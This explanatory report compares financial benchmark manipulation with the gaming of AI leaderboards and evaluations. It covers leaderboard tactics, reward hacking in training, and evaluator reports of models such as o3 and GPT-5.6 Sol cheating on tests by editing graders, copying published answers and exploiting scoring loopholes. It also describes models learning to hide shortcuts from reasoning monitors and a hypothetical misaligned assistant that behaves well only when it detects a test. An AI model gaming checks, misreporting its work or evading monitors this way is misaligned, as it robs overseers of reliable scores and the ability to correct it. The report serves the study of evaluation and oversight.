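Gordienko and colleagues calculated the measure for every model on two real leaderboards. One covered 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and the other covered 22 on MMLU, which has questions in 57 subjects. They also tested pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tests. The table gives the median result across models.

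| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

In this model, manipulating a test set has only a fixed cost, and Hernando-Veciana's theory favours the median over the mean in that case. But a test score can't exceed 100 percent, so the developer can't push one score to an extreme and soon has to move on to another test. That helps explain why the mean does about as well as the median on BIG-Bench Hard.

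These results are for a typical model, which is far from first place. The models close to the top matter more because their developers have the most realistic chance of winning. On MMLU, two models other than the leader could have reached first place with five subjects or fewer under the arithmetic mean, but none could have under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, ten tasks or fewer would have been enough for 19 percent of models under the arithmetic mean and 3 percent under mean win rate. The MMLU shares are uncertain because the 22 models came from only a few developers.

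The paper also proves that finding the cheapest choice of test sets under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for both leaderboards. When all test sets cost the same, a fast algorithm also guarantees an answer no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one.

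The assumption of perfect scores makes the developer's task look easier than it is. Training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. The study also counts every test set equally, although some are much larger and would take more computing power to train on.

However, a developer can raise a score without the actual test questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, distinguish training on the test set from training on the test task, where the developer uses other material that matches the test's subject and format. Leaderboard rules often don't forbid training on the test task, and outsiders have trouble detecting it. Gordienko and colleagues' measure doesn't include it.

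### How much was private testing worth?

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models on its users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Meta could compare the scores and release whichever version it liked. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers had themselves entered models from Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

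Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the paper's estimate of how much a developer gains this way. The paper gives two conflicting figures, a simulated gain of 100 points from ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve, and that the width they chose for it determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, a developer who tested 50 identical copies gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

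Most of this gap arises because the two sides counted different things as a gain. The best of 50 random draws lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so an 11-point gain implies that chance gives scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of ten draws lies only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance is unlikely to cause that much variation after thousands of votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the versions.

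Arena doesn't regard such a gain as a problem. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. This is a fair point if the chosen version is better in general, but a weaker one if the version merely suits the people who vote on Arena, or if a competitor didn't know it could test several versions too. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows.

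The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference, but the leaderboard still placed four other models between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

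A few points can change a model's rank because the scores are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model on Arena beat the model in 20th place only 58 percent of the time. On Arena's scale that is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. Gaining 11 points by luck could therefore move a model up three or four places.

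The advantage from this luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high and the next 3,000 are accurate on average, the combined score is only about 5.5 points too high. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Hays and colleagues point out that a leaderboard can remove the advantage by ignoring the votes from the private test.

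New votes don't reveal the scores the developer chose not to publish. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first public response for not addressing this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish the score of every version, with no option to withdraw it, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

Private testing also gives developers data. Developers who run their own models see all the prompts that users send to those models, and the paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. To test the value of such data, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500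 questions judged by an AI model. Models' results on ArenaHard and Arena generally agree closely, but a gain from tailored training might not carry over to Arena's human voters.

Llama 4 also raised doubts about fixed tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different tests.

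### Copies, votes and extra models

A developer can benefit from chance by entering several versions of a model, even if every version stays public. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36 percent.

Hays and colleagues simulated entering extra copies of a model, using Arena's scores and typical numbers of votes from January 2026. A single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had received fewer votes.

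Their remedy is to ask developers to rank their own models in advance. The leaderboard then lowers the score of any model that beats one its developer ranked higher. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1,045 and B scores 1,060, the leaderboard lowers B to 1,045. If the scores are reversed, A keeps its 1,060. The developer's best result is therefore always A's score, which is what it could expect from entering A alone. The method works without identifying which models are copies.

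The paper proves that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains almost nothing from extra copies under this rule. Honest rankings can also make the scores more accurate. However, a developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may want to rank the open model first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model doesn't pull the open model down on a leaderboard for open models. The researchers suggest ignoring a developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models, or making the correction separately within each leaderboard. They have tested the rule only in simulations.

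Other kinds of manipulation can have larger effects. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated three of them on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Dishonest votes raised a model by up to 20 places. Skewing the choice of prompts raised one by up to 15, as did adding extra models to the leaderboard, and combining these two methods raised one by up to 45. A rise of two or three places took less than 2 percent of the votes.

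The large numbers are maximums, and some models hardly moved. With extra models, the best possible gain averaged 2.7 places. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move with votes or extra entries, because a small gain in score took them past several others. The researchers did not try any of this on a live leaderboard, and Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. In their tests, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, so a leaderboard with twice the votes is only about twice as hard to push.

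Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering dishonest voting by blocking bots, verifying voters' accounts, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. The leaderboard could counter skewed prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. It could also limit the entry of many similar models.

They also tested a change to the formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. At the best setting, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Applying the new weights in full raised that average to 4.39. The change therefore limits extreme jumps but still allows small ones.

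### Why one rule looks both strong and weak

Scores were hardest to push under mean win rate in Gordienko and colleagues' study, while they look easy to push under Arena's formula in Fleisig and colleagues'. Yet the two rules are closely related to each other and to the Borda count, an old voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. If each test is treated as a voter and there are no ties, the Borda count ranks models in the same order as mean win rate.

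Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *R* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B)).

It then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, this ranks the models by overall win rate. Fleisig and colleagues chose their three kinds of manipulation because the Borda count is known to be vulnerable to similar tactics in elections.

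The studies reach different results because they let the manipulator change different things. In Gordienko and colleagues' study, the tests and competing models are fixed, and the developer can only raise its own model's scores. A Borda-like rule resists manipulation well here because each test can contribute only a limited number of points. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, the manipulator can add votes, influence the mix of prompts or change which models take part.

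A Borda-like rule scores each model against the others, so the ranking can depend on which models take part. Suppose model B beats model A on three of five tests, giving B a win rate of 60 percent and A 40 percent. Then model C joins. It finishes between A and B on the two tests that A wins, and last on the other three. A's average win rate rises to 70 percent, while B's stays at 60 percent. A now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

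Adding model C would not affect the order of models A and B if they were ranked by the arithmetic mean of their test scores. HELM, a widely used collection of AI evaluations, ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate on a leaderboard it introduced in 2025, both for this reason and because tiny differences in scores can change a win rate. Pairwise majority also keeps C from affecting the comparison between A and B, but it can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

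| What the agent can change | Arithmetic mean of test scores | Mean win rate on tests | Votes between pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model's scores on some test sets | 13 of 24 sets to reach first place | 22 of 24 sets to reach first place | Not applicable |
| Which other models take part | Existing models keep their order | Two existing models can swap places | Up to 15 places |
| Which prompts users send | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to 15 places |
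| Some of the votes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to 20 places |

The figures for test sets are medians for BIG-Bench Hard, and the figures for places are the largest gains in Fleisig and colleagues' simulations. An organiser who controls the list of models can use mean win rate with some confidence. If anyone can enter as many models as they like, the arithmetic mean is safer against extra entries, even though a developer needs fewer test sets to push it.

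### Limiting feedback and hiding the questions

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed an early remedy, the Ladder, for competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. An entrant who keeps every change that happens to raise the score will gradually fit the quirks of the test set. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. If the margin is half a point and the entrant's best score is 80, a submission that scores 80.3 leaves the leaderboard unchanged, so the entrant learns little from it.

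Later evidence suggests that this kind of overfitting harms rankings less than people feared. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared choosing models' training settings on the test data with choosing them on separate data. Scores were consistently higher when the test data was used, but the rankings were identical on three of five test collections. On the other two, a single pair of neighbouring models swapped places. However, every model in this comparison had the same advantage. A developer who was the only one to use the test data could still gain on the others.

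The Ladder also doesn't protect against a developer who already has the questions. Keeping them private helps, provided that the organiser controls who sees them. OpenAI, for example, paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and later used the results to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and the organiser, Epoch AI, kept their partnership secret until the model's release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no written commitment to rely on. Even when the questions are secret, a developer can practise on similar ones.

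### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues study a remedy that accounts for such practice, in which the organiser gives every model the same amount of training on the task before testing. Practice usually raises a score quickly at first and then more slowly, so after this shared training every model has already made the easy gains.

Their model compares the cost of overtaking the next model with the reward for doing so. If *R*_r is the reward for place *r*, and *c*(*e*_r) is the cost of the extra training needed to pass the model one place higher, overtaking pays when

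*R*_(r−1) − *R*_r > *c*(*e*_r).

This is the same profit condition, with a higher place on the leaderboard as the outside stake. The paper proves that if overtaking is worthwhile for even one developer, the competition has no stable outcome, meaning one where no developer wants to change its level of practice. If overtaking is worthwhile for none, the only stable outcome is that nobody does any extra practice and the models rank in order of underlying ability. Enough shared training leads to that outcome, because shared training can only increase *e*_r.

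To estimate how quickly the required effort rises, the researchers trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, using model size as a stand-in for ability. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 steps of shared training, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

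The second number is an extrapolation. The researchers measured only the first 3,000 steps and fitted curves to predict the rest, so a small error in the level at which a curve flattens could change the number greatly. All the models also came from one family, which makes them easier to compare than models from rival companies. The result is good evidence that overtaking becomes much harder, but the factor of more than 20,000 deserves little weight.

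For shared training, the organiser needs computing power and a way to train each model, which may be difficult when a company keeps its model private. The extra training also means the test partly measures how well a model learns from it, rather than what the model could do before.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that model comparisons on reasoning tests also depend heavily on the choice of training material. Some tests, such as the mathematics test AIME, have no official training set. MMLU has one, but it focuses on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. An organiser who chose poorly could favour the models that happened to learn most from that material, and a developer with influence over the choice would have another way to raise its score.

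## How do models in training push rewards and pass marks?

A developer who games a leaderboard has to decide to do so, whereas reward hacking can arise from training alone.

### What a reward is made of

If a program can check the answer, developers base the reward on tests, such as running code to see whether it gives the right results. For essays or advice, a second AI model may grade the output against written criteria. Developers also use reward models, which are trained on people's choices to predict which answers people would prefer.

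To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses to rank models. If one answer scores two points higher than another, about 88 percent of people should prefer it. These predictions are most reliable for answers similar to those people compared. For very different answers they may be badly wrong, and a model trained to score highly tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

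### How training strengthens a shortcut

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With the usual form of this penalty, the highest-scoring policy produces each output *y* with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*),

where π₀(*y*) is the output's probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The weaker the penalty, the more a difference in reward matters.

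Suppose *β* is about 0.145, so that one extra point of reward makes an output 1,000 times as likely relative to the others. A model attempts a coding task, and each attempt is an honest solution, a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the task, or a failure that gets no reward. The table compares three cases.

| Task and reward | Honest solutions before | Shortcuts before | Honest solutions after | Shortcuts after |
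|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 1 point for any pass | 10% | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Hard task, 1 point for any pass | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 83% |
| Easy task, 1 point for an honest solution and 2 for a shortcut | 10% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

A pass-or-fail reward is the same for an honest solution and a shortcut, so training preserves the ratio between them. This does limited harm on the easy task, where honest solutions were ten times as common at first. On the hard task, the model hardly ever solved the problem honestly, so nearly all the passes that training could reinforce were shortcuts.

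When scores have no upper limit, a shortcut can do better than honest work and take over even if it starts out rare. It ends up more common than the honest solution if

*r*_shortcut − *r*_honest > *β* × ln(π₀(honest) / π₀(shortcut)).

This has the same form as a trader's profit condition. The left side is the gain from the shortcut, and the right side, which corresponds to the trader's cost, is the gain needed to make a rarer behaviour the more common one. In the example, a shortcut that starts out ten times rarer needs to score only a third of a point more. Actual training only approximates this result, and it can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never produces.

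An averaged reward has a similar problem when one of its components has no upper limit. Suppose a grader scores answers for correctness, clarity and detail. A good answer gets 8, 7 and 6, an average of 7. A wrong but extremely long answer gets 2, 7 and 15, an average of 8, so it ranks higher. If each component is capped at 10, the long answer's average drops to about 6.3 and the good answer ranks first. Pass-or-fail rewards have a built-in limit, but they give no credit for honest progress that falls short of the pass mark.

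### What evaluators found in 2025

Outsiders rarely see a company's training runs, so most public evidence comes from testing finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models cheated even though their scores earned them no reward, and METR takes this as a sign of habits learned in training on similar tasks.

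METR focused on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, which made the scoring easier to get around. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, which would fit the example above, and METR ran the two sets with different supporting software.

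Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. After o3 proposed one such shortcut, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

METR then added one of four instructions to a task and ran each version 20 times. Three of the instructions told the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and the model still planned a shortcut in most runs. The fourth presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, and the model planned a shortcut in 14 of 20 runs. These are small samples from one task, and METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenarios were artificial.

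People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. METR notes that people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search records of its earlier tests for cheating. People then checked each case of successful cheating that the tool found. NIST published the results in late 2025.

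| Test set | Unintended route to a pass | Successful cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | Finding a published solution online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software faults | Reading a later, corrected version of the code | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without properly fixing the fault | Five by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, 15 software vulnerabilities | Producing the required effect without using the intended weakness | Several, by at least five models |

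These cases hardly affect scores on the larger sets, where five of 498 tasks is one percentage point. On a set of 15 tasks, a single loophole accounts for nearly seven points, and several models found the same loopholes.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Five models edited the tests that would grade their work on SWE-bench Verified, but this failed because the scoring system restores the original tests before using them. The low success rate therefore reflects the test sets' resistance to cheating as much as the models' behavior. NIST also warns that the search tool may have missed some cases.

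CAISI counts a result as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model "understood". An evaluator only needs to know whether a score measures the intended skill, whereas British prosecutors in the LIBOR cases had to prove what a trader believed. CAISI adds that when evaluators ignore loopholes, models that follow the instructions more faithfully unfairly end up with lower scores.

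Cheating is hard to count on ordinary coding tests because someone has to work out how the model got each pass. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic avoided this problem by building impossible versions of common coding benchmarks, in which the tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. According to NIST's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Because honest work can't succeed on these tasks, the rates overstate how often the same models would cheat on ordinary ones.

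### A score that depends on how cheating counts

By mid-2026, cheating could change the main result of an evaluation. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

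METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The test's longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the 270-hour figure is extrapolated from far shorter tasks.

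The lower figure is more credible, but it may not be the model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure understates that ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Undetected cheating counts as success, which overstates it. An overseer using the figure to judge danger should worry about understated ability, while a customer choosing a coding assistant should worry more about overstated ability.

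### Combining several reward models

A single reward model may give a bad answer a high score, so developers can use several and combine their scores. They can take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty from the mean when the scores differ. The table shows the results of these rules for three answers scored by five reward models, with a penalty of one tenth of the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
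|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.96 |
| Bad answer that fools one reward model | 4, 4, 4, 5, 18 | 7 | 4 | 3.96 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.96 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because of a single extreme score. The minimum and the penalty both rank it below the good one, as a median would. The third answer ranks first under every rule.

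Early experiments found both the benefit and this limit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied when a rising reward stops bringing better answers. They used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained groups of smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that a group scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and checked the results against the large model.

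In one test, the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement between scores almost eliminated the problem and improved results by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it without making the answers worse. But the large model was also a program, so the experiment could not detect mistakes about what people want that the large and small models shared.

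In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined the mistakes that reward models share. Groups of reward models did better than single ones. The best groups had members that went through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, rather than members that differed only in the final stage. Even the more varied groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same errors.

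A simple calculation shows why adding more reward models has a limit. Suppose each one's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *ρ*. The error of the mean of *n* reward models then has variance

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If the errors of different reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60 percent of a single model's, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 50 percent. Training can reduce the benefit further because it favours outputs that receive high scores from the whole group. The models' errors may be nearly independent on ordinary answers but still coincide on the unusual answers that training finds.

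METR used two methods to look for cheating in a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and an AI monitor read the record of each run. The score check found three cases and the monitor found four. Two of these were the same, so together the methods found five.

If the two methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so about one case would have gone undetected. If they tended to miss the same cases, more would have gone undetected. The numbers are far too small for a firm estimate, but they show the benefit of combining methods that use different evidence. By contrast, five graders that all relied on the same faulty CVE-Bench test would have recorded the same false pass.

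These combinations therefore fail on outputs that exploit an error all the reward models share, because the mean, the minimum and the penalty all depend on at least one model giving the bad answer a low score. The soil sensors had the same problem when drying the ground raised every reading, and the solution there was to find sensors that responded differently.

### When a penalty hides the evidence

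Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can check that reasoning too. In a trial with OpenAI, METR designed a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's reasoning on 2,752 of METR's past requests. OpenAI ran it and returned the 15 most suspicious cases and ten random ones. METR confirmed that the suspicious cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, though the text was terse and often not in full sentences.

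METR warned in 2025 against penalising a model in training whenever such a monitor finds cheating. The model can avoid the penalty, and get the same reward, either by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't catch. METR pointed to OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in subtler ways instead.

In October 2026, Google published figures from a case in which this seems to have happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had been reaching the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

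| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, while its solutions suggested that it was taking more. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by 26 percent, in line with the features in its solutions. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

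Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process had no access to the reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts themselves became more common, since training can reinforce them even without a penalty on the reasoning. The comparison was also only one small run, and the figures for unmentioned shortcuts depend on recognising them from the solutions alone.

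*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In Frankel and Kartik's model, data become less informative as more depends on them, which also supports this policy. If the reasoning does not affect the reward, training puts no direct pressure on it to change. However, training on the answers can still alter the reasoning that leads to them, so even an unpenalised record of reasoning may become less reliable.

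METR's alternative is to use the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then fix them, without lowering the model's reward when it is caught. Once a fault is fixed, exploiting it no longer raises the model's reward. This takes more effort than subtracting points, and someone has to understand each fault well enough to fix it, but it doesn't reward the model for hiding that it has exploited another one.

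### A trading agent that learned to move a market benchmark

The same kind of training can lead a trader to manipulate a market benchmark, at least in simulation. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, built an artificial market in which ten ordinary traders and one manipulator bought and sold a single asset. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all their trades. The manipulator could hold at most ten units of the asset, but it had an outside stake equivalent to 40 units, whose value rose or fell with the benchmark.

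In this first version, the researchers wrote the trading strategies themselves. The manipulator could shift the price of its orders by one of five amounts, from zero to 5,000. The asset was worth about 100,000 on average. The researchers then looked for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another. In every market setting they examined, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500.

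In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added manipulative strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its own trades. The manipulator earned less from trading but more than made up the difference through its outside stake. With that gain included, the traders in the market were better off as a group, and the losses fell on outsiders who held the opposite side of contracts tied to the benchmark.

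## Which market remedies carry over to AI oversight, and where does the comparison fail?

Seven of the remedies that markets tried have a counterpart in AI oversight.

| Market remedy | Example from markets | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are costly to fake | Rates from actual loans | Tests that run a model's work, with the answers out of reach | One loophole can make many inputs cheap to fake |
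| Independent sources | Prices from several exchanges | Graders with different training and methods | Graders often share errors |
| Unpredictable sampling | Randomly timed snapshots of quotes | Secret or randomly chosen tests | A model may recognise a test |
| Delay before a number takes effect | Price oracles that wait | Releasing or ranking a model only after a check | Waiting is expensive when rivals don't |
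| A smaller stake on any one number | Moving swaps away from LIBOR | Safeguards that tighten in steps | In training, the reward is the whole stake |
| An independent administrator | The New York Fed's calculation of SOFR | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | The developer controls their access |
| Surveillance with penalties | Trading records and fines | Searches of test records, lower scores, publicity | Penalties can teach a model to hide |

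Making inputs hard to fake is the market remedy that carries over most directly, because an evaluator controls the conditions of a test. NIST cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models searching the internet for answers to test questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many AI test sets, performance fell by about 15 percent. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of legitimate reference material, but blocking one site was an easy way to make copying harder.

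Reducing how much depends on a signal works better for release decisions than for training, because in training the reward is what changes the model. Even in training, an overseer can leave a second signal out of the reward, as Google does with its models' written reasoning.

### How often must an overseer audit?

Suppose an agent gains *G* from an inflated score and pays *c* to inflate it. With probability *q*, an overseer audits the score and catches the inflation. The agent then forfeits the gain and loses a further *L*. Inflating pays when

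(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *c*.

Audits therefore deter the agent once *q* exceeds (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*). The table gives this threshold for a gain of 100.

| Further loss *L* | Inflating costs 10 | Inflating costs 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 60% | 30% |
| 350 | 20% | 10% |
| 800 | 10% | 5% |

An overseer can therefore audit less often if faking an input costs more or the penalty is larger. Without either, auditing may not be enough. If an audit detects only 80 percent of inflated scores, an overseer facing the top-left case would not reach 90 percent even by auditing every score. With a loss of 50, the same overseer would have to audit three quarters of the scores.

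The condition applies only if the audit comes before the agent collects *G*. If the audit comes afterwards, the agent keeps the gain and benefits from inflating its score when *G* − *qL* > *c*. With *L* = 50, it then benefits even if the overseer catches every inflated score. To deter the agent at *q* = 0.6, *L* would have to rise from 50 to 150. There is a strong argument for withholding the reward until the audit ends, because this has the same effect as adding all of *G* to the penalty.

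AI audits often come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside evaluator can't fine a developer, so it can mainly hurt the developer's reputation. That can be enough to deter manipulation. Currency dealers changed their conduct after the first press report of collusion, before any fines. But the same loss deters less as the gain from cheating grows. If the gain *G* is 1,000 and the loss *L* is still 50, audits have to catch 94 percent of inflated scores instead of 60 percent.

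For a model in training, the loss is a lower reward. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task nearly always fail and earn nothing, while a shortcut earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability *q*. If a caught shortcut also earns nothing, shortcuts earn 1 − *q* on average, which beats failure unless the monitor catches every one. If a caught shortcut earns −1, the average is 1 − 2*q*, which is worse than failure once the monitor catches more than half. Training can also favour shortcuts that the monitor misses, as seems to have happened in Google's accidental experiment. *q* then falls as training continues, and a penalty that worked at first may stop working.

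### When a model can tell a test from real use

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should allow for models that recognise a test and adapt to it. People already design simpler products to do this. Some phones speed up during common performance tests, and some computer viruses are built to avoid the decoy machines that antivirus companies set up. Kovařík and colleagues also argue that game theory can expose weak assumptions in the case for a model's safety.

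In the paper's main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. The company releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code. At the start, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code once released.

If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1 percent, passing every test would reduce the chance that the assistant was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can always tell a test from real use will write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards. Passing is then no evidence either way, and the company should still see a 50 percent chance of misalignment.

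An assistant that can't distinguish tests from real use has to write insecure code at the same rate in both. A higher rate does more harm after release but makes release less likely. If a misaligned assistant gains nothing from secure code and faces 1,000 tests, its best rate is about one insecure program in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test and, if released, produces about ten insecure programs. With 10,000 tests, its best rate would be about one in 10,000. Its chance of passing would still be 37 percent, but it would produce only about one insecure program after release, so the extra tests would limit the harm without making the assistant more likely to fail.

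The paper's formula also implies that a small stake in honest use can deter such an assistant completely. Suppose each insecure program after release is worth 1 to the assistant and each secure one is worth *u*. With 1,000 tests, its best strategy is never to write insecure code if *u* is at least 1/1,001. Failing one test would forfeit the value of all 10,000 uses, which is the loss in the audit condition.

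This result doesn't hold if real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that never appears in tests. The assistant can then write insecure code only when it sees the sign, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If instead the tests often contain a recognisable sign, its absence suggests real use. The assistant then has reason to misbehave whenever it sees no sign, and a test without one can catch it.

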